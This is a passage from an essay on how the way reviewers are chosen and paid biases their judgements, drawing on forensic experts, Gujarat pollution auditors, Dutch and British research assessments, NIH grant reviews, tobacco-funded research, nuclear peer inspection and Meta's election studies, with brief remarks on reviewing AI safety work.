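Courts in the United States hear from forensic psychologists and psychiatrists when deciding whether an offender is likely to commit another sexual crime. The prosecution and the defence can each hire an expert, and the two often disagree. Lawyers may hire people who already lean their way, or working for a side may change an expert's judgement. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) separated the two explanations by assigning each expert to a side.

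The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an experiment in which researchers offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on two standard risk tests. In return, the practitioners agreed to do paid consulting on real case files. The researchers led some of them to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The 108 experts scored the same four offenders on both tests.

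Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores to the same offenders. The effect was much larger on the more subjective test, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Because the researchers had assigned the sides, lawyers picking sympathetic experts could not explain the difference. In real cases, such picking would probably widen the gap further.

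If one client hires a whole panel, this kind of loyalty adds to the members' shared bias, which neither averaging nor recusal removes. The finding about subjective tests should concern anyone who commissions a panel, since judging "viability" leaves more room for interpretation than adding up points on a standard form.

But a panel differs from an expert in a trial. A lawyer obviously wants one answer, while a university board may want to hear about a weak department, perhaps to justify closing it. Panel members may not feel they have a side, or they may feel loyal to the scientists they meet and not to the board. The experiment shows that experienced professionals can shift their judgement on such slight grounds, but we can't predict from it which way a panel would lean.

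### Auditors whom the polluter did not choose

The experiment most relevant to how reviewers are appointed and paid took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for some factories but not others.

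The old system had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But factories still chose and paid the auditor, typically about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

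The sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee in the first year | Whatever the two sides agreed | 45,000 rupees for every audit |
| Fee in the second year | Whatever the two sides agreed | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |
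| Checks on readings | Very few | A random 20 per cent |

For the re-checks, engineers from independent colleges visited factories unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The median re-check came ten days after the audit. Auditors knew that re-checks were possible but not where they would happen. In the first year, the rules did not specify a penalty for inaccurate work. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next most accurate quarter of auditors earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee remained 45,000.

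Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers re-check a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors there. For airborne particles, auditors had put 73 per cent of these factories just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it). The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal.

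Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 per cent, to around 5 per cent of readings. But auditors still put 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's own reports under each set and found that it reported higher pollution for factories that had not chosen it than for those that had. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

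A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that factories under the new rules had cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories. The dirtiest ones improved the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. Factories had reason to fear these penalties, because about 10 per cent of the sample had had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment.

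The experiment cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The researchers argue that the parts depended on one another. If the only change were a higher fee, an auditor could keep the money and still measure nothing. If the only change were re-checks, auditors would still worry about pleasing the next customer. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid too little, the fee would not cover the measurements. Non-experimental comparisons suggest that the accuracy bonus in the second year helped further.

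How much of this applies to a research institution depends on what the reviewer is judging. Nobody can re-measure an institute's "societal relevance" ten days later, as a second engineer can re-measure a chimney. Paying panel members a bonus for agreeing with a second panel would also be risky, since it would reward them for guessing the usual opinion. Some parts of a review can be re-checked, such as whether the PhD figures are correct or whether an analysis gives the published result when someone else runs it. Many tests of AI models can be re-checked too, so pooled payment and random re-checks may suit AI assessors better than they suit Dutch panels.

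The effect on pollution is less likely to carry over. Factories had a regulator to fear, whereas a Dutch board can disregard its panel as long as it publishes its reasons. More honest reports would still inform readers, but the institution might not change much.

### Telling people about the conflict

When people don't remove a conflict of interest, they usually disclose it instead. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which disclosure made matters worse. Participants guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from someone who could look at the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers disclosed the incentive to some of the participants whose advisers earned more for high guesses.

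Advisers who gained when participants guessed high recommended higher figures, and they exaggerated even more when the participants knew about this incentive. The participants discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their guesses worse. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the participants had been warned. Or they may have expected the discount and raised their figures to compensate, much as the panel does in the theory of advice when the board learns to subtract 10 points.

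Later experiments suggest that disclosure is more useful in some settings. In 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict often refused it if they would have to disclose it. In 2013, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, as though ignoring it would insult the adviser. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

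For expert panels, these findings support disclosure before appointment, when a candidate can still decline and a board can choose someone else. They give less reason to rely on a declaration printed in the final report. The board reads that report in private and has weeks to think about it, so it will probably feel less pressure than a participant sitting opposite an adviser. But it still has to guess how much to discount the panel's advice, and a declared grant from the institute is little help in judging this.

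### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments randomised the independence of a panel judging a whole institution, and no other experiment seems to have done so. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns in 134,991 existing grant reviews at four Norwegian funders, so it cannot show what would happen if an institution lost its say over who reviews it.

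A direct test would be to send two panels to each institute, one nominated by the institute and one chosen by an outside body. With enough institutes, the average difference between the two panels' scores would show how much nomination by the institute affects scores, even though nobody knows the institutes' true quality. At the Dutch academy's rates, a second panel of five would cost €6,000 in fees, plus travel, and the second review would take more of the staff's time.

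Suppose nomination raises scores by 0.4 points and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, as they did for the insiders in the earlier example. If the five members' errors were independent, the experiment would need about 20 institutes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If discussion made each panel no more reliable than a single reviewer, it would need almost 100. Several countries working together might manage either number, but the experiment would still miss any bias that both panels shared because they came from the same field.

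## What the records of real panels show

Expert panels have judged whole institutions for decades, and some have left detailed records of decisions that affected real money and careers. But a department with a member on the panel may also be a better department, so a high grade does not prove favouritism.

### Twenty years of Dutch scores

Dutch panels used to give each research unit a score as well as a written verdict. *Twenty years of research evaluation* (van Drooge, de Jong and colleagues, 2013) compiles 222 panel reports from 1994 to 2012 for the Rathenau Instituut, which studies Dutch science policy. The reports cover 4,765 units, most of which were marked from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The table shows the average marks under each protocol.

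| Protocol | Quality | Productivity | Relevance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.70 | 3.53 |
| 1998 | 3.88 | 3.70 | 3.93 | 3.72 |
| 2003–2009 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| 2009–2015 | 4.39 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.28 |

The average scores rose on every criterion in every round, even though the definitions of the scores became stricter. In the 1990s a 4 meant "good", but from 2003 it meant "very good" and internationally competitive. If the research had stayed the same, the scores should have fallen.

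Dutch research may really have improved, but a committee that checked on the system in 2007 and 2009 concluded that panels were inflating their scores. In response, the 2009 protocol tightened the definitions. A score of 3, which had meant that a unit "will probably make" a valuable contribution, now meant that it "makes" one. The average quality score still rose by another quarter of a point.

By the last round, the most common mark on all four criteria was a 5, the top of the scale, and van Drooge and colleagues found barely any difference between units. A shared bias usually cancels out when a board compares two units, but not when it pushes both scores to the maximum. If one unit deserves 4.2 and another 4.8, and the panel is a point too generous to both, both get a 5.

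The records also offer a weak test of whether control over the panel caused the inflation. Until 2003 the association of universities organised reviews of whole disciplines at once. After that, each institution's board could organise its own review and appoint the panel. The average for quality rose by 0.23 points between the first two protocols, by 0.26 across the handover and by 0.25 afterwards, so there was no obvious jump when the boards took over. (The stricter meaning of a 4 may have hidden one.)

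Van Drooge and colleagues also found little support for the common suspicion that a panel reviewing a single institution is kinder than one reviewing several together. Single-institution reviews averaged 4.16 and joint ones 4.05 under the 2003 protocol, and both averaged 4.37 under the next. But the institutions or their association organised all of these reviews, so the comparison does not show how a panel chosen by someone else would have scored.

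Panels had a reason to score generously, whoever appointed them. Low scores often had direct consequences, such as an order to improve, so a reviewer who gave a group a 2 could expect to make trouble for people she might meet at the next conference. Giving a 5 harmed nobody, since high scores rarely brought a unit any money.

The 2015 protocol cut the scale to four categories, and the current protocol abolished it. By then the scores had lost most of their use. Van Drooge and colleagues had already pointed out that the Dutch system exists to improve research and account for public money, and that neither purpose needs a ranking. Readers also could not always see how a panel had got from its arguments to its score. Without numbers, a panel has to rely on its arguments, but inflation is harder to detect, because someone would have to read hundreds of reports to notice that panels had gradually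 started writing "excellent" where they would once have written "good".

### British grades and citation counts

Britain has graded the research of university departments since 1986, for many years through the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) and since 2014 through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Unlike the Netherlands, Britain uses the grades to allocate funding. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) estimates that each publication with the top grade in 2014 was worth about £10,000 a year to its university.

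Butler and McAllister (2009), in *Metrics or Peer Review?*, examined the 2001 grades for political science, using 4,400 submissions and the 28,128 citations to them. The best predictor of a department's grade was citations to its work, and the second best was whether it had a member on the panel.

Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so would other things. The organisers may have picked panel members from strong departments, and citations may not have fully measured that strength. Or a panel member may have known what the panel wanted to see and helped colleagues prepare a better submission. This may have mattered more in political science than in some other subjects, because its departments were spread across old and new universities while the panel came mainly from the old ones. This would be more innocent than favouritism, but departments would still have earned their grades partly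 by knowing the system. The seats weren't assigned at random, so these records aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

Butler and McAllister thought good quantitative indicators could replace large committees. Whether the two would give the same results depends on whether one compares individual papers or whole institutions. *The Metric Tide*, an official review published in 2015, compared the grades and citations of individual papers and found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Traag and Waltman objected that the REF exists to judge institutions, not papers. Errors about single papers partly cancel out across a department, much as individual reviewers' errors do across a panel.

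They therefore compared the percentage of each department's work that received the top grade with the percentage of its papers that were among the most cited tenth in their field and year. The correlation was above 0.8 in physics, chemistry, economics, clinical medicine and public health, but only 0.39 in mathematics.

Some earlier studies reported correlations above 0.9, but many of them compared totals. A large department has more top-graded papers and more highly cited papers simply because it has more papers. In mathematics, using totals raises the correlation from 0.39 to 0.96, and the higher figure mostly reflects differences in department size.

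Traag and Waltman also estimated how much the grades would change if a second panel repeated the exercise. In physics, the citation-based share typically differed from the panel's by almost 3 percentage points, when about 30 per cent of all submitted work got the top grade. A second panel would have differed from the first by roughly 2 points. In many fields, a rerun would have changed a typical department's total of top-graded work, which largely decides its funding, by 10 to 15 per cent. These estimates depend on assumptions about how often reviewers err, because the REF did not release the grades of individual papers.

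The agreement between citations and grades in physics does not show that the panel was right. Most people who cite physics papers are physicists, as were the panel members, so a fashion for an unpromising line of research would raise both. Some REF panels, including physics, could also consult citation counts while grading, which probably increased the agreement.

### The NIH's reviews of its own laboratories

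The NIH spend most of their money on research elsewhere, but they also run large laboratories. Each institute with laboratories has a Board of Scientific Counselors, made up of outside scientists who visit and advise its leaders. The board reviews each senior scientist at least every four years, whereas a Dutch panel judges a whole unit. The boards look mainly at what the scientist has achieved since the last review, and their advice can lead the institute to expand or cut a laboratory.

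In 1994 an external advisory committee led by Paul Marks and Gail Cassell examined this system. It found that the NIH's laboratories were uneven in quality and that some boards were more rigorous than others. Part of the problem was that the scientific directors, who ran the laboratories, also had a large say in who reviewed them and in what happened to the reviewers' advice.

The NIH have since made the reviews more uniform and given more oversight to a deputy director above the individual institutes. Boards therefore depend less on the managers whose laboratories they visit, but the NIH still appoint the members and can replace them, even those with no ties to any laboratory. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the NIH had dismissed dozens of board members.

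The boards discuss individual scientists in private, so outsiders cannot track the ratings over time as van Drooge and colleagues did with the Dutch scores.

### Reviewers who have cited the applicant

Researchers have much better records of how the NIH awards grants to scientists at other institutions. The economist Danielle Li concludes in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) that reviewers are both better informed about projects in their own area and biased in favour of them. An earlier version (Li, 2013) describes her method and results in detail.

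Li studied 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the NIH's main type of project grant. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations and write better applications, so she could not simply compare applicants who had a close reviewer with those who did not.

Instead, she used the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and typically give eight to ten applications a detailed first reading. Temporary members attend when needed and read one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members, but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence. As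 far as she could measure, these applicants were equally good.

Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. The NIH expects applicants to have strong preliminary results, so they often publish the work whether or not they win the grant. She found the papers each applicant published on the proposed topic around the time of the review, up to a year after it, and counted their later citations. The grant is unlikely to have paid for research that appeared so soon.

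Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 per cent. Li attributes about 0.5 points of this to bias, because applicants gained that much regardless of quality. An applicant's quality would have needed to improve by a quarter of a standard deviation to gain as much. But reviewers who had cited an applicant also helped committees recognise good work. When a permanent member had cited the applicant, every 100 later citations were associated with a 1.09-point increase in the chance of funding, compared with 0.67 points otherwise.

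To see which effect was larger, Li estimated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like all other applicants. About 2.7 per cent of decisions would have changed, and the funded projects would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer citations. The advantage of using close reviewers is therefore small, and Li calls it weak in the published article. In the American Economic Association interview *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she added that the bias can still do harm, because students from outside the usual circles may avoid a field that looks like a club.

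NIH rules kept an applicant's co-authors, colleagues and former supervisors out of the decision. The bias Li found remained after these recusals, so it is probably the best available measurement of an insider conflict.

The study's main weakness is its reliance on citations to measure quality. If committees wanted something that citations don't capture, Li could mistake a sensible preference for bias, or miss real bias. She argues that she has not mistaken a preference for bias, because committees with close reviewers paid more attention to citation-based quality. She also cannot detect a bias that a whole committee shares, because she compares only applicants at the same meeting.

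Differences between committees mattered more than these ties. For the median committee, an application one standard deviation better than another was about 6.3 per cent more likely to win funding. If the committee had ignored close relationships, this would have fallen to 4.7 per cent. At the 75th percentile the figure was 13.3 per cent, and in the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to succeed. Li allowed for chance in these estimates, but such committees may have had aims that citations don't measure, such as supporting newcomers.

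### Supervisors, co-authors and colleagues

In Spain, researchers could study the personal ties that the NIH excludes. Candidates for promotion there had to pass a national examination before a committee in their discipline, whose members were drawn by lottery from the eligible professors. Chance therefore decided whether a candidate faced a former supervisor who was eligible. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) used this lottery to separate the effect of a tie from the quality of the candidate, with data on around 30,000 candidacies and 1,000 committees. Committees rarely applied rules on conflicts of interest, so even supervisors judged their own students.

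In a 2012 version of the paper, Zinovyeva and Bagues report that having a co-author or supervisor on the committee helped a candidate as much as an extra standard deviation of research output did. A weaker tie, such as an evaluator who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped about a quarter as much.

An evaluator might favour a former student out of loyalty, or because she knows that he is better than his publications suggest. To find out which, the researchers followed the candidates' later work. If the evaluators had known about hidden strengths, the candidates they helped should have done better afterwards than others who won promotion. Candidates with weak ties to their evaluators did, but those with strong ties had poorer research records than the others, so loyalty seems to have outweighed knowledge in their case.

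The lottery makes this the strongest study of whether ties help. It is less conclusive about why, because a promotion changes people's careers. A candidate whose supervisor brings him into the department may get more teaching or administration, and then publish less than he otherwise would have. Zinovyeva and Bagues also judge candidates by their research, although a committee may reasonably value good teaching that only a colleague has seen.

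In 2008 Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten published a study of applicants to Sweden's medical research council. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer scored about 15 per cent higher than applicants with similar publication records but no tie. Ties were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may be due to applicants with ties writing better proposals than their publication records predicted. Sandström and Hällsten were repeating a 1997 analysis in which Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found that the same council favoured men and applicants with ties. In the 2008 study, women scored about 10 per cent higher than men with similar records, but applicants with ties still had an advantage.

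In the 1997 study, council members also could not score applicants with whom they had a tie, but the remaining members still gave those applicants higher scores. Perhaps they wanted to please the recused colleague, or expected the same courtesy when their own students applied. The same could happen on an expert panel of five who spend two days together, because everyone will know why a member has left the room.

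### Why close reviewers were kind in one study and harsh in another

Li's result seems to conflict with the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. An important difference is that NIH reviewers, unlike those evaluators, knew whose proposals they were reading. Li also counted reviewers as close only if they had cited the applicant, so she may have measured respect for a person's work as much as interest in a topic. Boudreau and colleagues matched medical keywords instead, so their close evaluators could include people who worked on the same disease but had never cited the applicant.

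The evaluators in the experiment also worked alone. A permanent NIH member can speak up for an application to the whole committee, and Li's estimates include any effect this has on the other members.

The proposals also differed. Those in the experiment were short, while the NIH applications described research that already had substantial results. If a short proposal has four flaws and each should lower its score by half a point, a specialist who sees all four will score it a point lower than an outsider who sees two. An application based on nearly finished research probably has fewer flaws for the specialist to find, so her knowledge is more likely to help the applicant.

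Specialists may therefore be stricter about the work in front of them but more lenient towards people whose work they recognise. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes another study of real committees that fits this explanation. Researchers used AI to compare more than 40,000 abstracts and found that selection committees preferred candidates whose research resembled their own, regardless of the quality of the candidates' publications.

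A panel that visits an institute knows whose work it is judging and hears from those people in person, so Li's study is probably a better guide to its behaviour than the experiment. Her figures give a rough value for b, the shared bias in the error formula. If institutes' true quality has a standard deviation of one point on the ten-point scale, a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation means b = 0.25. With the individual errors from the earlier example, five insiders then have an expected squared error of 0.26, far lower than the 0.80 for five independent outsiders.

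But Li measured the effect of one close permanent member on a committee of about 30 people. On a panel of five neuroscientists, all five may have cited the institute's work. If their effects add up, b is 1.25 and the expected squared error is 1.76, more than twice that of the outsiders. Nobody has tested whether they add up, so even the best study of insider conflict doesn't show whether an all-insider panel is a good idea. A panel with one or two close specialists is more like the committees Li studied.

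Personal ties had larger effects than shared interests in these records. In Spain, having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate about as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. At the NIH, having a permanent reviewer with closely related research interests helped an applicant as much as an extra quarter of a standard deviation of quality. The ratio is only rough because the two studies measured quality differently and the committees differed in size. It still suggests that recusal, though imperfect, targets the more serious problem.

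None of these academic records covers reviewers who depend on the reviewed institution for their income, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. The Gujarat experiment remains better evidence about that kind of pressure than any records from universities and research councils.

### When citations are a poor yardstick

Most of these studies need an independent measure of quality, and nearly all of them use publications or citations. The argument over whether NIH scores predict success also relies on these measures. In a 2015 article, Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 funded applications and found that grants with better scores went on to produce more citations and patents (Science in the Classroom presents the article for students in *Does peer review choose the best science?*). A reanalysis of 102,740 of these grants, covered by the trade magazine Lab Manager, disputed the finding.

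The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the reanalysis kept only grants that had scored in roughly the top fifth, and scores predict much less within such a narrow range. Pier and colleagues' experiment had a similar limitation, since all 25 applications had won funding.

Citations are a reasonable if imperfect measure of the quality of published university research. They are much less useful for unpublished work, which other researchers cannot cite. Li could measure the quality of rejected applications only because so many of the applicants published their results anyway. Citation databases also miss some published work. In Traag and Waltman's data, the citation index covered 90 to 95 per cent of submissions in the natural sciences but only about 10 to 30 per cent in the arts and humanities, which is too little to rank history departments sensibly. The problem would be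 worse for an AI company that publishes its most reassuring safety studies and withholds the others.

Citations also measure attention rather than correctness. A paper that wrongly claims a safeguard works gains a citation from every later paper that refutes it. Someone who repeats a safety test and gets the same result has done valuable work, but few people will cite it. Li recognises a related problem, that famous scientists attract citations partly because they are famous. A panel that favoured them would look like a good judge of quality by this measure.

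In safety-critical work, the worst mistake usually matters more than the average result. Suppose one panel selects research with 3 per cent more citations than another's choices, but overlooks a fault that could cause a serious accident. A grant funder might still prefer the first panel, because one bad project among hundreds is a small loss, but an aviation regulator would not. Li's finding that close reviewers slightly improve the average therefore does not show whether they are good at catching rare but dangerous errors.

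Citations may also arrive too late to inform a decision about whether a system is safe to use. In the life sciences they usually peak one to two years after publication, and a regulator or company often has to decide sooner.

Researchers can sometimes study favouritism without waiting for later results. Bramoullé and Huremović (2017) assume that evaluators know things about connected candidates that are not in the file. Decisions about these candidates should then look more random than decisions about strangers when a researcher has only the file. Pure favouritism would make promotion more likely without adding this randomness. They applied the method to academic promotions in Spain. However, it needs many similar decisions, and safety reviews of AI systems are still few and varied.

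For safety research, a better measure would be whether the panel's judgements proved correct. One could record whether dangers the panel called unlikely later occurred, but serious accidents are rare, so a careless panel could look accurate for years. Repeating some of the tests the panel relied on would give an answer sooner, as the re-checks did in Gujarat.

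## Case histories from tobacco, nuclear power and social media

A university department that does badly in a review may lose money or a few staff positions, but the organisations in the next three cases had more to lose. US cigarette companies faced evidence that their product killed people, nuclear operators feared another accident, and Meta faced accusations that Facebook was damaging American democracy. All let outside experts examine some of their work, but on very different terms.

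| | Tobacco research | Nuclear plants | Meta's election studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experts | The cigarette companies | An institute that the operators founded | Two academics whom Meta had approached |
| Who paid | The companies | The operators | Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from it |
| What the experts could see | Applications for ordinary grants | Plants, staff and records | Code and aggregated data, but no raw data on individuals |
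| Who could publish | Holders of ordinary grants | Nobody, as the reports were confidential | The academics |
| What happened | A court found that the companies had deceived the public | The regulator closed a plant after two years of private warnings | The studies came out, and people still dispute what they mean |

### The cigarette companies' advisory board

By the end of 1953, several published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The main US cigarette companies responded by founding a body to fund research on smoking and health, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. They hired the respected geneticist Clarence Cook Little as its scientific director. A Scientific Advisory Board of academic scientists decided which applicants should get grants. The companies paid for everything and approved the board's members.

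The council told the public that the board chose independent scientists, who then had "complete scientific freedom". Even *Council for Tobacco Research*, an entry in SourceWatch, a wiki highly critical of the industry, accepts that this was partly true. Holders of ordinary grants could publish what they found, and the money does not seem to have changed their opinions. When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists with council grants in 1989, over 90 per cent of those who replied agreed that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases. But many grants paid for basic biology that could not settle whether cigarettes were dangerous, and the board had no say over the companies' own laboratories.

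The council was stricter about research close to the main question. In the early 1970s Freddy Homburger exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke under a contract that gave the council more control than an ordinary grant would. He found tumours in the animals' throats. He later said that the council's representatives had pressed him not to call the tumours cancer, and that his funding then ended.

The council also ran "special projects", which did not go through the board. The companies' lawyers played a large part in choosing them. Frontline's *Science to Order* describes special projects on second-hand smoke in the 1980s, including one with an $855,000 budget to measure people's exposure. In 1978 Robert Seligman of Philip Morris noted a lawyer's opinion that the council had acted as a "front" for such projects, although it was sometimes reluctant and had occasionally refused. At a meeting in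 1981, an industry lawyer explained that a proposal became a council project if the council's scientific director liked it, and that otherwise the lawyers ran it themselves because "we did not want it out in the open".

In its racketeering lawsuit against the companies, the US Department of Justice (2003) argued that they had used these projects partly to find and prepare scientists who would testify on their side. It discussed the projects under the heading "Special Research Projects and Witness Development".

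Honest review of part of a programme can make the whole programme look trustworthy. Suppose the board reviews 90 of the council's 100 projects and approves only sound ones, while lawyers choose the other ten for their usefulness in court. Readers who know about the distinguished board will probably trust any paper with the council's name on it. The ten projects the lawyers chose may also get the most attention, because the companies will quote them at trials and hearings. Recusal would not help, since the board members are all already doing their job properly.

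The ordinary grants also helped the tobacco companies, even when the results had nothing to do with smoking. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces from the court's opinion, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The strategy included encouraging objective research. As long as respected scientists were still studying the question, the companies could claim it was unanswered.

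The council closed after the companies settled with American states in 1998. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades, and an appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. Her opinion (republished by vLex) includes findings on how the industry selected and approved the board. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, she also found that the companies had recognised in internal documents that smoking was linked to disease, while denying it in public. The board could not have learned this from reading grant applications.

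### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

The cigarette companies all gained from doubt about smoking, whereas the interest that nuclear operators shared gave them a reason to find fault with each other. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described their fear, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and still pay for it.

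INPO regularly sends each plant a team made up of INPO employees and staff on loan from other operators. The loaned staff know from experience what good practice looks like. The team watches people work, inspects equipment and interviews staff. It then reports privately to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant. In the 1980s the ratings ran from 1 (the best) to 5.

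INPO does not publish its reports or ratings, so it must press operators to improve in other ways. Rees described an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how their plants compared, which embarrassed those near the bottom. The industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could also demand to see a company's INPO reports as a condition of cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carries out its own inspections and can close a plant. Rees thought INPO's private persuasion worked partly because managers knew the NRC might step in if persuasion failed.

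Persuasion worked badly at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run and partly owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC. In December 1984 an INPO team found that performance was declining and told the company's top two executives. A year later, the next team found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. INPO gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low" and met him privately a few months later.

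The regulator was worried too. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors, and in November the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive. INPO's next team found some improvement, and the rating rose to 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. It would not let either reactor restart until the utility had a detailed plan for running the plant safely. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first told the utility's managers, without success. INPO's teams had noticed poor supervision, but Pate's account of their visits before the shutdown does not mention sleeping operators. Staff can hide this behavior more easily from visitors than from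 someone who works every shift with them.

In December 1987, even after the shutdown, the company refused to show INPO the interviews from an internal investigation. Pate called to insist that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts, and three days later an INPO manager read the interviews at the company's headquarters. Witnesses had described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and at least one recalled a time when everyone there was asleep.

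Confidentiality also let the company give its own version of what reviewers had found. Its chief operating officer told Pate that a consulting firm had blamed the plant and not the company's headquarters. The next day, the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems did start at headquarters, and that he had clearly told the company so weeks earlier. Pate did not accuse either man of dishonesty, but thought the company's leaders could not face the problem. Three days later, they told the NRC that the trouble lay mainly at the plant. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, did not accept this. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called his response the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard Zech give.

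Austin accepted responsibility but wrote that Pate had raised "no new substantive issues". He pointed out that the company had been running improvement programmes since 1985 and had now hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation. Pate had asked for copies of his letter to be sent to every board member, the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin and the chief executive both left within months, and the plant reopened in 1989.

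INPO had identified the plant's underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown, which is impressive for a body that depends on the operators' money. But people living near the plant could not see its ratings. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, had already challenged this kind of secrecy in 1984, when it asked the NRC for reports on safety incidents that INPO had given it in confidence. INPO argued that plant staff would speak less openly if such reports became public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them. INPO's argument is plausible, since its teams rely on people admitting mistakes. But at Peach Bottom, secrecy also meant managers could ignore bad reports without having to explain themselves to the public.

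### Meta's election studies

In 2020 researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, approached Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University about studying the platforms' effects on that year's US presidential election. The founders of Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, joined as an independent observer.

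The academics had much better terms than the tobacco industry's board. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from Tucker's research centre, the Center for Social Media and Politics, sets out those terms. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academics had the final say over the text. They also registered their plans in advance, which made it harder for anyone to drop an awkward result unnoticed.

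Wagner observed more than 350 meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta had still influenced the work. The academics could check code and watch analyses on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data on their own computers. They could test a few changes to the feed, such as showing posts in chronological order, but Meta would not let them invent new designs that might reduce polarisation.

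They also had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After the journal *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team in the project had. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's researchers had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer much.

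The order of the papers also favoured Meta. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they told Wagner that these studies were least likely to find large effects. But the academics had their own good reasons to agree, because experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

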